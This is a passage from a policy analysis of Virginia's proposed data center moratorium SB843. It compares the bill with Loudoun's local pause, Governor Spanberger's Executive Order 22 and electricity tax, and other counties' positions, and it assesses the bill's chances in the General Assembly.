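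Loudoun may have chosen 12 months for a legal reason. The Code of Virginia gives a locality up to 12 months to decide on a rezoning, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer, so Loudoun could argue that it is only taking the time the law allows. That argument is weaker for an application that had been pending since the spring. The Data Center Coalition has warned that the pause could lead to legal disputes.

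Loudoun wants the pause so that it has time to finish rewriting its data center rules. The current phase began in September 2025 and covers siting, substations, on-site power, battery storage, noise and building heights, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds*. The county expects to finish in spring 2027, about six months before the pause should expire. The expiry would come about two weeks after Loudoun elects its supervisors in November 2027, so candidates will probably have to say whether they would extend the pause.

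| | Loudoun's pause | SB843, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2026 | July 1, 2027 |
| Length | 12 months | 3 years |
| Rezonings and special exceptions | Postponed | Barred |
| Site plans for by-right projects | Continue | Barred |
| Substations | Postponed, with possible exceptions for reliability | Barred if they serve only data centers |
| State permits and grid connections | Not affected | Barred |
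| Who could end it early | The county board | The General Assembly |

The difference on site plans matters less in Loudoun than it would elsewhere. Loudoun ended by-right approval for data centers in 2025, so its pause should cover nearly every new proposal that isn't exempt. The same pause would leave out many projects in a county that still allows data centers by right.

A supervisor who votes for Loudoun's pause might also support SB843, or might think the county's pause makes a state one unnecessary.

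### The Golden Substation

Twelve days before the pause, Loudoun's board voted 6–3 to approve Dominion's Golden Substation in Sterling. Chair Phyllis Randall, Briskman and TeKrony voted against it, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3 after deal to power Sterling* (2026). Supporters said eastern Loudoun needed the substation for reliability. Opponents said Dominion hadn't dealt with concerns that supervisors had raised when they delayed an earlier vote.

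The approval followed a deal about a nearby Vantage Data Centers campus. Dominion had told Vantage that it couldn't supply power until 2040, so Vantage runs natural gas turbines there around the clock. Neighbors have complained for months about the emissions and a constant high-pitched noise. Under the deal, Dominion will connect the campus in about two years, and Vantage will then remove the turbines.

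A company that makes its own power can keep running without the grid, so blocking its connection may only prolong the noise from its turbines. Dominion's connection would arrive around the end of 2028, in the middle of SB843's three years. If the connection still needed a state approval then, the bill might keep the turbines running until 2030 or later. Perry could prevent this by exempting connections for data centers that already operate.

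### Randall, Reid and responsibility for the growth

Randall and David Reid, a fellow Democrat and state delegate from Loudoun, have argued over which level of government let the industry grow so large. According to All Virginia News' *David Reid Responds to Phyllis Randall on Data Center Responsibilities* (2026), Randall had pointed to the General Assembly's actions and to an unelected official's decision from 26 years earlier, and Reid answered in an op-ed about what the county and the state each control. The article, published on October 15, two days after Perry released SB843, doesn't connect the dispute to the bill.

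The zoning history suggests that the county bears most of the responsibility. Tom's Hardware reported that by 2000 Loudoun had voted to class data centers as office parks, which let companies build them with little oversight. Randall probably meant this decision, although Tom's Hardware describes a vote, not an official's ruling. Either way, later boards could have changed the rule. Loudoun had 29 data centers in 2007 and has more than 250 now, so almost nine in ten were added at least seven years after the decision. Randall became chair in 2016, and the board didn't end by-right approval until 2025.

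Randall has a better case on taxes and power lines. The General Assembly created the sales tax exemption and has extended it, and the State Corporation Commission approves big transmission lines. When supervisors voted on the Golden Substation, they had no say over the overhead lines that would connect to it, because the commission had already approved them.

The county allowed the data centers, and the state made them cheaper to equip and approved the power lines that supply them. Counties can already refuse most data centers once they end by-right approval, as Loudoun has done. A statewide halt is therefore easier to justify by the costs that no single county controls, such as those of power lines.

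### Prince William and the power to defer

Prince William County has also become much less welcoming to data centers. In a June 2026 resolution, the county began rewriting the rules for its Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, where it had allowed data centers by right (Prince William County, 2026). On September 22, the board voted unanimously to end automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

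Between those votes, in July, the board rejected a change to the county's land use plan that would have cleared the way for a data center campus of nearly 2,000 acres near the Loudoun border. The 8–0 vote came after a five-hour hearing and was "a rarity for data center proposals," according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. The campus would have had 43 million square feet of data center space, more than four times the total in the county's fully equipped data centers at the end of 2025.

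Some residents want the board to go further. In late October they rallied at a data center campus in Gainesville and asked for a 12-month pause on new applications, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause* (2026).

Supervisor Kenny Boddye had asked the state for similar help on August 14, two months before SB843 appeared. He wants localities to have explicit authority to defer decisions on resource-intensive industrial projects, including data centers, while officials study the effects on water, power and air quality. Kiser (2026), in *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects as Spotsylvania*, reports that Boddye planned to ask the county to add the request to its legislative agenda, the list of what it wants from the General Assembly.

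Boddye's proposal would remove the legal doubt that has held back other counties. Stafford, for example, was still processing 11 data center applications under its current rules in July, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026). Unlike SB843, the proposal would also let counties approve data centers they wanted.

But a power to defer would do little about regional costs, because developers could move to the next county and connect to the same grid. The General Assembly would also need to set a time limit. Otherwise, a board could block a project by studying it indefinitely, and the owner would never get a decision to challenge in court.

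Kiser describes several ties between Boddye and the industry. Boddye has received substantial campaign contributions from data center developers and landowners and abstained on the 2023 vote that cleared the way for the PW Digital Gateway, a huge data center project that has since collapsed. Boddye is also director of government affairs for a development firm that is marketing a West Virginia site for data centers.

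Donors with land in Prince William would presumably lose from a delay there, while Boddye's employer could gain if developers turned from Virginia to a neighboring state. The job is the more serious conflict for this request, and voters should know about it. Still, the request's merits don't depend on who made it, and it is consistent with Boddye's recent record. Boddye has pushed to end by-right data centers in the county, supported higher taxes on large electricity users and voted against more very large projects.

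The Virginia Association of Counties and the Virginia Municipal League, which lobby for local governments, have also long advocated local control. In 2025, the counties' association fought legislation that would have weakened local control over where solar farms go. The same principle would favor Boddye's request over SB843, because the request would expand what a board may decide, while the bill would take a decision away. The principle is less helpful to members who want the state to act because they can't, or would rather not, refuse data centers themselves.

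### Spotsylvania's call for a statewide pause

In August 2026, supervisors in Spotsylvania County, about halfway between Washington and Richmond, voted 4–2 to urge Governor Spanberger to enact a statewide moratorium so that Virginia could study the data center industry's future, Kiser reports. Perry gives much the same reason for SB843, but the bill didn't exist yet, so the vote can't count as support for a three-year halt or a ban on grid connections. Spanberger also couldn't easily do what the board asked, because stopping every county from approving data centers would almost certainly take a law.

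A county may ask the state to pause data centers that it could often refuse itself, because refusing alone is risky. If Spotsylvania turned a developer away, the developer might build in Stafford or Caroline instead. Spotsylvania would lose the tax revenue and could still end up with the power lines. A statewide pause would remove that risk, at least within Virginia.

The moratorium would also shift some of the blame for blocked projects from county boards to the state. Landowners can lose a lot of money when a board rejects a data center. FOX 5 DC reports that a family farm in Woodbridge, Prince William County, worth about $2 million, was listed for $50 million because of demand for data centers. The listing agent planned to lower the price, but even a fraction of it would give an owner good reason to lobby a supervisor or sue.

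Other localities acted on their own. Front Royal, in Warren County, adopted a moratorium in June, according to Venable, and w.media reports that Chesapeake's city council approved an eight-month pause. Frederick County chose the safer method of changing its zoning so that data centers would no longer be allowed by right. Localities can clearly impose pauses in practice, at least until someone sues. It is unclear whether those pauses would survive a lawsuit, so a county attorney has good reason to be more cautious than a city council under pressure from residents.

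### Counties that want data centers

SB843 would apply equally to Loudoun, which has 250 data centers, and to counties that have none. Loudoun would keep most of its data center revenue, but a county that wanted its first data center might not have one open until the mid-2030s.

Several counties have a stake in the proposed moratorium. In central Virginia, Goochland created its overlay district to attract data centers, and Louisa has used data center revenue to cut taxes. Botetourt, near Roanoke, negotiated with Google. Mecklenburg, in the rural Southside region along the North Carolina border, has had a Microsoft campus near Boydton since the early 2010s. In the far southwest, which has been losing coal jobs for decades, Wise County already has a data center, and local promoters have marketed former mine land for more.

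State policy has encouraged companies to build data centers in economically distressed localities. A company normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs to qualify for the sales tax exemption, but in these localities it needs only $70 million and 10 jobs. It would be strange for Virginia to offer these easier terms and then forbid the same localities to approve the projects.

The money would also matter more in a rural county. Suppose a rural county raises $40 million a year in local taxes, and a data center like the $800 million one in the earlier examples pays it $8.5 million a year. That payment would be about a fifth of the county's local revenue, but less than 1% of what Loudoun already gets from data centers. The roughly 50 permanent jobs would also be far more noticeable in a small county than in Loudoun.

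A real county would probably keep less than that. Many counties have lower tax rates than Loudoun or offer discounts to attract companies. Virginia's formula for school aid also counts the value of a county's real estate, so a new building worth $400 million would reduce the state's share of school costs. The formula doesn't count the computers, so the county can tax them without losing school aid.

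The industry's warning that projects will leave Virginia is most convincing in these regions, which are far from northern Virginia's networks. A company has little reason to wait three years for a site in Mecklenburg County when it could build a few miles away in North Carolina.

The argument for a moratorium based on Virginia's electricity costs is also weaker in part of the far southwest, where some customers buy power from Old Dominion Power, which belongs to a Kentucky utility outside PJM. This does not apply to much of Southside, which Dominion serves.

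These counties may overestimate what they would be giving up, though. A rural county is more likely to get one or two campuses than hundreds of buildings. Its tax revenue would then probably depend heavily on when a single company replaces its servers. If that company left, the county would have few other large taxpayers.

A board that wants a data center also doesn't speak for everyone in its county, as complaints from Goochland and Botetourt residents show. In April 2025, supervisors in Pittsylvania County, in Southside, rejected a proposal for a large data center campus with its own gas plant after strong local opposition. People who live next to a proposed site may see little of the growth that President Trump cited on August 31, 2026 as a reason for communities to welcome data centers.

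Perry could address much of the fairness objection by exempting localities that have few or no data centers. But under a blanket exemption, developers shut out of Loudoun and Prince William would rush to the localities with the smallest planning staffs and the least experience negotiating with them. It would be safer to let a distressed county request exemptions one project at a time, once the utility shows that it can supply the power without raising other customers' bills.

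## The governor's response and her alternative to a moratorium

Governor Abigail Spanberger opposes data center moratoriums in general but has taken no known public position on SB843. She wants Virginia to keep approving data centers while making them pay more and follow stricter rules. Many of those rules would require legislation, so the General Assembly will probably debate her plan and Perry's bill in the same session.

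### Spanberger's statements on moratoriums

Spanberger, a Democrat, took office in January 2026. In May she called the taxes data centers pay "substantial and essential" to basic local services, including schools and first responders, Augusta Free Press reported.

In a Politico interview published on July 6, Spanberger described data center bans as "walking away from the table," according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026), and said the industry was important to national security as well as the economy. The interview touched on a call for a moratorium by Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey. Perry didn't release SB843 until three months later, so the remark is evidence of Spanberger's general view rather than a response to the bill.

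Her phrase suggests that a state refusing data centers gives up its chance to bargain with the companies. That argument is good against a permanent ban but weaker against a three-year halt, because companies hoping to build in 2030 would still want to negotiate and might accept rules they would fight today. Virginia would also still have about 400 operating data centers to regulate.

In the same interview, Spanberger asked what moratorium supporters would tell "the localities that get 50 percent of their local revenue from data centers." The quotation comes from Steidler's *Gov. Spanberger’s Clarion Comments on Data Centers’ Benefits*, an admiring article from the Lexington Institute, a think tank. The 50% figure looks high. Data centers supply about 45% of local taxes in Loudoun, which has more of them than any other county, and about 28% of general fund tax revenue in Prince William. A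 pause on new approvals also wouldn't take away what existing data centers pay. Her warning about union jobs in the building trades is stronger, since construction workers depend on a steady supply of new projects.

On September 18, Spanberger announced a regulatory plan without a moratorium. Eleven days later, in Danville, she said she wanted data centers to generate more power on site and acknowledged that some rural counties had "solar fatigue" (Yancey, 2026, *Spanberger wants to see data centers generate more power on site*). The state's October energy plan also relied on making data centers pay their costs.

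If the General Assembly passed SB843 as Perry drafted it, Spanberger would be more likely to veto it than sign it. Lawmakers could override a veto only with two-thirds votes in both chambers. But Spanberger has reasons to stay quiet about a veto for now. She needs votes for her own plan from some of the lawmakers who want a pause, and companies worried about a moratorium may be more willing to accept her rules.

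### The electricity tax

Virginia's new tax on data centers' electricity grew out of a dispute among Democrats over the sales tax exemption, which runs until 2035. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, wanted to end it in 2027. Spanberger argued that breaking existing agreements could hurt Virginia's reputation as a reliable place to do business, WTOP (2026) reported. In June, Spanberger and House Democrats proposed a commission to study the industry's costs and benefits, according to Augusta Free Press.

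Clean Virginia sided with Lucas. Its executive director, Brennan Gilmore, said 67% of Virginians supported ending the tax breaks and called the House's budget "badly out of step with the public," Augusta Free Press reported. House Speaker Don Scott described the conflict as "a civil war among Democrats," and it threatened to cause the first government shutdown in Virginia's history, according to Virginia Business.

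Spanberger's argument about reputation is strong for companies that built data centers because they had signed agreements with the state. But it isn't a reason for Virginia to keep offering the exemption to companies without agreements.

Lawmakers settled the dispute on June 22 by keeping the exemption and adding the electricity tax. Spanberger signed the budget on June 30, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

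The law, Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026 until July 1, 2028. A data center that drew a steady 100 megawatts would owe about $9.6 million a year. The tax doesn't apply to facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services. If several companies share a data center, whoever is responsible for the electric bill owes the tax on that power. Companies also owe it on electricity they generate themselves, even from solar panels.

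The state can keep no more than $600 million from the tax in any fiscal year. The SCC, which collects the tax, must refund any excess, minus its administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what each paid.

Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) gives an example in which the tax raises $650 million in its first year. The SCC would then have $50 million to return. An operator that had paid 1% of the tax, or $6.5 million, would get back $500,000. Its final cost would be $6 million, or slightly more once the SCC subtracted its own costs. The refund would come after July 1, 2027, without interest.

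The cap stops the state's revenue from the tax from growing once collections reach $600 million. Beyond that point, each new data center only reduces what the others pay after refunds. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, concludes that lawmakers wanted to balance the budget, not discourage data centers. The cap and the tax's short duration support that reading.

The tax may not reach the cap right away. Steidler reports that the state expects $1.2 billion over two years, which would require collecting the full $600 million each year. That would take an average data center load of about 6.2 gigawatts. Data centers served by Dominion drew about 4 gigawatts at the system's peak in 2025. If they drew that much around the clock, they would owe about $385 million a year. The rest would have to come from growth and from data centers served by other utilities. That is plausible, but operators may not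 get a refund for the first year.

Spanberger said in a July 2026 press release from her office that the tax would make data centers "pay their fair share." The tax recovers at most a little over a third of the roughly $1.6 billion in state revenue that the sales tax exemption cost in its latest year. The money goes to the state's general fund, so it doesn't lower electric bills. The tax also expires seven years before the exemption does, so lawmakers will probably have the same argument when they write the next two-year budget in early 2028.

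### Executive Order 22

On September 18, Spanberger signed Executive Order 22 and announced a larger set of proposals called the Data Center Accountability Framework. She said the industry had expanded "without a coordinated or clear plan" for its effects on bills, water, land and air, Krishnan reported in September. Perry later described the problem in much the same way.

The table separates what the order did from what Spanberger proposed, mostly for the 2027 session.

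| Subject | Executive Order 22 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy agreements | Bars state executive agencies from signing or requiring them | Bar agreements between localities and developers |
| Local approval | No change | End by-right approval above 25 megawatts |
| Noise, air and water | Tells agencies to develop stricter standards | Set strict standards for water use, land impacts and energy efficiency |
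| Power on site | Orders a review of diesel and other backup generation | Encourage solar and wind backup, and limit on-site gas generation |
| Electricity costs | No change | Make utilities charge large users a fairer share of transmission and generation costs |
| Speculative projects | No change | Require larger financial commitments from developers up front |

Spanberger also wants to stop subsidizing data centers through the state's site development programs, exclude large future ones from its fast-track permitting, and help communities negotiate better agreements with developers. The order separately creates a task force on AI's risks to workers, privacy and cybersecurity.

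The ban on agencies' secrecy agreements took effect at once. The rest of the order mainly requires agencies to develop new standards, which could lead to rules later. A future governor could also cancel the order, so the protections Spanberger wants would be more secure in a law. Her term ends in January 2030, about six months before SB843's moratorium would end.

#### Secrecy agreements

Nondisclosure agreements prevent officials from telling the public about a developer's plans. Of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, 25 had such agreements, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*, which cites an article by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby. The order doesn't bind those localities. Spanberger's proposed ban would bind them, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data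 center secrecy* (2026), but it would require legislation.

That ban would respond to complaints like those in Botetourt County, where residents said the board had negotiated with Google without public input. It would let officials talk about a project earlier, but a board could still keep quiet unless the law also required disclosure.

#### By-right approval

The 25-megawatt rule would give residents a public vote on large data centers that staff in some counties now approve automatically, or "by right." It would matter most outside Loudoun and Prince William, which have already ended by-right approval. The data center under construction near the November rally in Hanover, for example, was a by-right project.

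Lawmakers would have to decide whether the limit applied to each building or to a whole campus. If it applied to each building, a developer could avoid a vote on a 100-megawatt campus by dividing it into five 20-megawatt buildings.

#### Water and power

The 2026 budget already made some water rules law. New data centers in the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area that complete an air permit application after January 1, 2027 must use air cooling, closed-loop cooling, or only recycled water and stormwater, according to Greenberg Traurig. DEQ must set its criteria for water scarcity areas by July 1, 2027, and data centers in those areas would have to use more efficient cooling as far as practicable.

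Spanberger's ideas about on-site power are harder to reconcile. A data center that makes its own electricity needs less from the grid, but the easiest way to make enough around the clock is to burn gas, which the framework would limit. Solar panels and wind turbines would need large batteries to supply power as steadily, and the new electricity tax gives companies no discount for using them. If lawmakers limited gas generation without making the cleaner choices practical, data centers would probably draw more power from Dominion.

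#### Electricity costs

Spanberger has already had some influence on electricity costs without a new law. Her administration urged the SCC to stop utilities from charging other customers for data centers' infrastructure, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*. Cardinal News reported that a group of Democratic lawmakers wrote to the commission in support. The SCC's July 31 order did much of what they asked, but SCC staff had made a similar case, so the result can't be credited to Spanberger alone.

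The framework would also cover the cost of power plants, which the July order left out. Its goal is more ambitious than fair payment. The blog post *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"* (lowkell, 2026) quotes a passage of the executive order stating that data center growth "should lower—not raise—energy costs." That could happen if data centers paid for everything built for them and also helped pay for the existing grid. But JLARC projected the opposite in 2024, and Virginia doesn't control the regional capacity prices that have pushed bills up.

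### Reactions to the September plan

Reactions ranged from "too much" to "not enough," according to Cardinal News' *Reaction to Spanberger’s data center plan* (2026), a same-day collection of comments from legislators and from business, environmental and energy policy groups.

Several leading environmental groups criticized the lack of a moratorium. Critics also objected that the plan had no cap on data centers' total load and didn't change their tax exemptions, Krishnan reported. A cap on load could have addressed capacity prices more directly than any of Spanberger's proposals.

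Supporters called the plan the "most comprehensive and aggressive" effort of its kind in the country. At Blue Virginia, a Democratic blog, lowkell found it "really excellent overall" but noted that many people wanted a pause. A person can reasonably want both, since a pause would cover the time until the plan's rules for data centers are ready.

Businesses have understandable reasons to think the plan does too much. A developer could lose an automatic approval, have to put down more money, and face limits on gas turbines while waiting years for a grid connection. Replacing a staff review with a board vote would also create more of the "uncertainty" that Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition complained about when Loudoun reconsidered its exempted projects. If the only options were Spanberger's plan and SB843, the industry would probably choose her plan, because a company can meet a tougher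 standard, whereas SB843 would block approval of any new site until July 2030.

The plan didn't end legislators' push for a moratorium. By October 16, lawmakers had filed several bills to pause data center development, and some felt the governor's proposals didn't go far enough, according to The Alexandria Brief. Democrats' support for Spanberger at the SCC suggests that they disagree with her more about whether to keep approving data centers than about who should pay for them.

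### How the plan compares with SB843

Spanberger's plan would still allow new data centers that met the new standards, though those above 25 megawatts would also need the locality's approval. SB843 would allow none until July 2030. The plan could therefore let in many more data centers, depending on how often local boards refused them. Prince William's board has recently been willing to refuse them, but Goochland's has tried to attract the industry. SB843 would give someone living next to a proposed site in Goochland much more certain protection, though only for three years.

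The two approaches differ even more on approved sites. Spanberger said her standards would apply mainly to future projects but that she expected existing data centers to comply over time, Krishnan reported. Unlike SB843, her plan could therefore help people who live near noisy generators today. SB843 might also stop a finished building from getting electricity, which her plan wouldn't do. That part of the bill would probably be among the hardest for Spanberger to accept, given her concern during the budget dispute about breaking agreements.

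Spanberger's plan would probably do more for household bills before 2030. It would change how utilities divide their costs, which can affect bills soon after the SCC approves new rates, while SB843 would mostly affect bills after 2030. But her plan doesn't limit growth, and rising costs could outweigh households' savings. A pause would address that problem better if it permanently lowered demand rather than just delaying it.

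On **local choice**, the plan is much closer than SB843 to what county governments have asked for. Counties could still approve data centers and would have a clearer chance to refuse them, but rural counties could no longer attract large ones by promising automatic approval. SB843 would take the decision away from every county. Residents who distrust their supervisors may prefer that if they expect to lose a public vote.

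Virginia could also adopt both the moratorium and Spanberger's framework. The framework contains many of the rules that SB843, as reported, doesn't require anyone to write, and a pause would keep developers from getting approvals before those rules took effect. But her rules would normally take effect on the same day as the moratorium, so neither would stop a rush of approvals in the spring.

After July 1, the need for a pause would depend on how long agencies took to finish their standards. The 25-megawatt rule could apply immediately, but DEQ and the SCC might need a year or more to set noise limits and new electricity rates. A moratorium that ended when those rules were ready, or at a set deadline if they weren't, would fit Spanberger's plan better than a fixed three years. It would still conflict with what she said in July, so she would have to decide whether a short pause also counts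 as walking away.

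## State legislators and the bill's path through the General Assembly

SB843 will reach Spanberger only if both chambers of the General Assembly pass it. No legislative leader is known to have endorsed it. The Senate seems more open to a pause than the House of Delegates, where leaders sided with the governor in the budget fight and a committee shelved a milder moratorium in February 2026.

Democrats hold 21 of the 40 Senate seats and 64 of the 100 House seats, apart from any vacancies left by the November 2026 elections. But party control is a poor predictor of votes on data centers. Josh Thomas, a Democratic delegate from Prince William, said early in 2026 that the new majorities hadn't clearly changed who supported or opposed reform, according to Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026).

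### What the leaders have said

Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tempore and finance chair, has come closest to supporting a halt. In August 2026, two months before Perry released SB843, she said a statewide moratorium deserved serious consideration, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia's Data Center Boom*. She had already held town halls around the state to press Spanberger over data center tax breaks, according to E&E News' *'Read the damn room'*. Her interest in a moratorium may be partly tactical, since companies that fear a halt have more reason to accept higher taxes.

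Lucas is also vice chair of a joint legislative panel studying the industry. At its first hearing, Lucas asked whether data centers were taking workers away from other construction, especially housing. The quoted question was about a shortage of workers, though the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, presented it as a complaint that the companies pay too much. If there is such a shortage, some of the electricians who lost data center work under SB843 could work on housing instead.

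Scott Surovell, the Senate majority leader, has no known position on SB843. In January 2026 he said that regulating the industry would probably take "a year, or two, or three to fully flesh out," according to Royal Examiner's *These Bills Aim to Regulate Virginia Data Center Siting* (2026). He was talking about writing rules while construction continued, though his timeline is about as long as Perry wants for planning. He also said lawmakers had to be prudent because companies had invested billions. A moratorium that could stop approved projects would be hard to reconcile with those remarks.

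Creigh Deeds, who chairs the Senate's Commerce and Labor Committee, hasn't taken a known position either. His main data center bill of 2026, which failed, would have made companies meet clean energy and efficiency standards to keep their sales tax exemption.

In the House, Speaker Don Scott wanted the state and localities to keep offering tax breaks, according to Augusta Free Press' *Louise Lucas to the 'Data Center Diva'*. Lucas responded by calling him "Amazon Don." But Luke Torian, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee and represents part of Prince William, agreed with Lucas on seeking another $1.6 billion from data centers over two years, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*. The final budget included only $1.2 billion in expected revenue from the new electricity tax.

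Scott, Torian and the chair of the House commerce committee have no known positions on SB843. House budget writers might worry that a pause would reduce revenue from the electricity tax, but the loss should be small if the bill applied only to new sites. Data centers already running would keep paying the tax, which expires one year after the moratorium would begin.

The Royal Examiner reported in a November headline that Spanberger and Virginia Democrats were pitching "data center limits" for 2027. The phrase could describe either the governor's plan or a three-year moratorium, but it fits the governor's plan better.

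The Republican leaders, Ryan McDougle in the Senate and Terry Kilgore in the House, have no known positions on SB843. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Mark Obenshain was among those concerned in March about taxing data centers, so he seems unlikely to vote to stop the industry from growing. But some other Republicans have gone further than most Democrats in opposing data center growth.

### Members who want limits

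Danica Roem, SB843's co-patron, has been one of the industry's harshest critics. In January 2025, when few lawmakers wanted to keep data centers out of their districts altogether, Roem called herself the industry's "carrion bird of prey," according to the public radio station WVTF. In 2026, she proposed budget amendments to end the sales tax exemption. Ending it would have added an estimated $1 billion to state revenue in the first year and $1.1 billion in the second.

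John McAuliff, a Democratic delegate whose district includes parts of Loudoun and Fauquier, has concentrated on costs and pollution. His HB507, now law, requires future data centers to use cleaner backup generators. His HB503 would have kept utilities from charging households for power lines and plants that mostly serve data centers. Both bills are based on the expectation that companies will keep building. He has no known position on SB843 but would be an obvious ally for Perry in the House.

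Irene Shin, a Democratic delegate from Fairfax, sponsored HB1515, the 2026 moratorium bill, and HB892, the 2026 law on investigating utilities' demand forecasts. The two bills complement each other because a pause is easier to design when the state knows how many requests for power are real. Shin is not known to have publicly endorsed Perry's longer version.

Senator Glen Sturtevant of Colonial Heights, south of Richmond, made the strongest Republican call for a halt. Earlier in 2026 he had sponsored SB552, which would have had DEQ review and enforce site assessments for large data centers. After the bill failed, he wrote to Spanberger asking for an executive order to halt data center approvals and development while Virginia was still deciding "whether they can be accommodated at all," according to WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium*.

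Sturtevant's reason was partly that developers who no longer felt welcome in northern Virginia were moving toward the senator's district, according to WHRO's *Does Virginia need a moratorium on data center construction and development?* (2026). This is a good argument for a statewide pause rather than county ones, and it also applies to Spotsylvania.

On August 3, 2026, Perry and Senator Richard Stuart, a Republican from Westmoreland in eastern Virginia, asked Spanberger to call a special session on groundwater. A state study had just found that eastern Virginia's groundwater probably couldn't supply a new data center that used evaporative cooling. Stuart had also sponsored SB466, a bill to make data centers solely responsible for the costs of their power demand.

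Michael Webert, a Republican delegate from Fauquier, was a co-patron of Perry's 2025 bill on whether other customers were subsidizing data centers. He said the district would "inherit a lot of infrastructure," including high-capacity power lines that constituents didn't want.

None of these three Republicans is known to have endorsed SB843, but it would make sense for Perry to ask them first because they represent people who worry about new power lines, wells or relocated projects. Republicans from Southside and the far southwest, where some counties want their first data center, have more reason to refuse.

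### HB1515 and the bills for 2027

The Alexandria Brief reports that SB843 is one of several bills for 2027 that would temporarily pause data center development. HB1515, which a committee postponed to the 2027 session, is the best comparison because the House has already considered it.

Shin introduced HB1515 on January 23, 2026, as its only patron. It went to the House Rules Committee, according to Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026), although it dealt with zoning and the House has a Counties, Cities and Towns Committee for local government matters. House speakers assign bills to committees and traditionally chair Rules themselves, so the assignment gave the leadership close control over the bill.

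A subcommittee voted on February 2 to carry the bill over to 2027. The full committee agreed four days later by voice vote, according to BillTrack50's *Local approval of data centers; temporary moratorium* (2026), so there is no tally of who supported the delay. By March, lawmakers had carried over or left in committee about half of the session's data center bills, Seltzer reported.

A committee can carry a bill over to the next year instead of voting it down. HB1515's status is therefore uncertain. BillTrack50 lists it as dead and the Virginia Conservation Network counts it as defeated, but its last recorded action was to continue it to the next session. Sponsors often file a new bill instead of reviving an old one.

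| | SB843, as reported | HB1515 | Sturtevant's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 1, 2027 | July 1 after passage | Immediately |
| End | July 1, 2030 | When utilities meet all pending connection requests, or July 1, 2028 | No date reported |
| Local approvals | Barred | Final approvals barred for new data centers | Halted |
| State approvals and grid connections | Barred | Not affected | No details reported |
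| Form | Law | Law | Executive order |

If lawmakers passed HB1515 unchanged in 2027, its moratorium would start on July 1, 2027 and end no later than July 1, 2028. It would last at most a year, compared with three years under SB843.

The connection trigger probably wouldn't end the moratorium before its final date. Some of Dominion's customers face a seven-year wait for power, and the bill refers to "all pending requests," so one large project still in line could keep the moratorium in place until then. The wording also leaves open whether requests filed after the law took effect would count. If they did, developers could keep adding requests, and the list might never clear.

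Lawmakers couldn't easily combine this trigger with SB843, because the bill's ban on grid connections might keep utilities from ever meeting the condition. A compromise that used the trigger would have to drop most of the ban, which would please developers with approved projects and probably the Piedmont Environmental Council.

Such a compromise would have seemed unlikely in February 2026, when legislators had "no intention of stopping the data center boom, even temporarily," according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia legislators cast a wide net on energy* (2026). By October, several of them had filed bills to pause data center development. But any one legislator can file a bill, so the number of bills is weak evidence of how many members would vote for one.

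### What passed and what failed in 2026

The votes on Roem's SB94 best show what this legislature accepts. They come from *Siting of data centers; site assessment, high energy facility* (2026), a bill history by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), a nonprofit that tracks state politics.

The Senate first passed SB94 21–18, with one abstention. That version required a developer to study how much noise a large new facility would make at homes and schools within 500 feet. It also would have let localities approve these facilities only on land zoned or used for industry, with some exceptions. The House passed its own version 80–14, the Senate rejected it, and a committee of three senators and three delegates worked out a compromise. On March 14 the compromise passed 91–4 in the House and 29–10 in the Senate.

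The Virginia Conservation Network's description of the signed law covers the noise study, optional studies of water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests, and disclosure of the power lines and substations a project would need. It doesn't mention the industrial-land rule, so the negotiators probably removed or weakened it. If they did, that may help explain how a bill that barely passed the Senate won support from nearly three quarters of those voting, because the rule was the only provision that limited where counties could allow data centers.

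At least 27 House Republicans and eight Senate Republicans must have voted for the compromise, because Democrats didn't have enough members to produce the vote totals alone. The House had already voted 90–7 to pass a similar bill by Thomas, HB153, on January 29, four days before the subcommittee shelved HB1515.

In the Christopher Newport University poll that Cardinal News cited, 81% of Virginians wanted a law requiring noise studies for data centers near homes or schools, so members took little political risk in voting for these bills. The SB94 votes show that many Republicans will regulate data centers. But a moratorium would cost developers and landowners much more, so those votes are weak evidence of whether Republicans would support one.

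Bills that would have given the state more control did worse. Thomas's HB155 would have required new facilities that use more than 25 megawatts to get a certificate from the SCC, which would have considered their effects on other customers' bills, the environment and public health. Applicants would also have needed energy storage, carbon-free power or a plan to reduce their demand. Thomas said Virginia needed "an adult in the room." The legislature rejected HB155 and its Senate companion, SB619 (Heckt, 2026, *General Assembly nixes bills that required data centers to get SCC certificate*).

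SB843 is more restrictive than HB155 because no company could get an approval during the moratorium, whereas a company could have met the terms of HB155's certificate. Some members may still find SB843 easier to support because it is temporary, while the SCC's new power under HB155 would have been permanent.

Perry's SB339, on transmission costs, also failed. Perry had argued that without the bill, families and small businesses could keep subsidizing data centers' transmission costs even with those centers in a separate rate class. The SCC's July order has since addressed part of that complaint.

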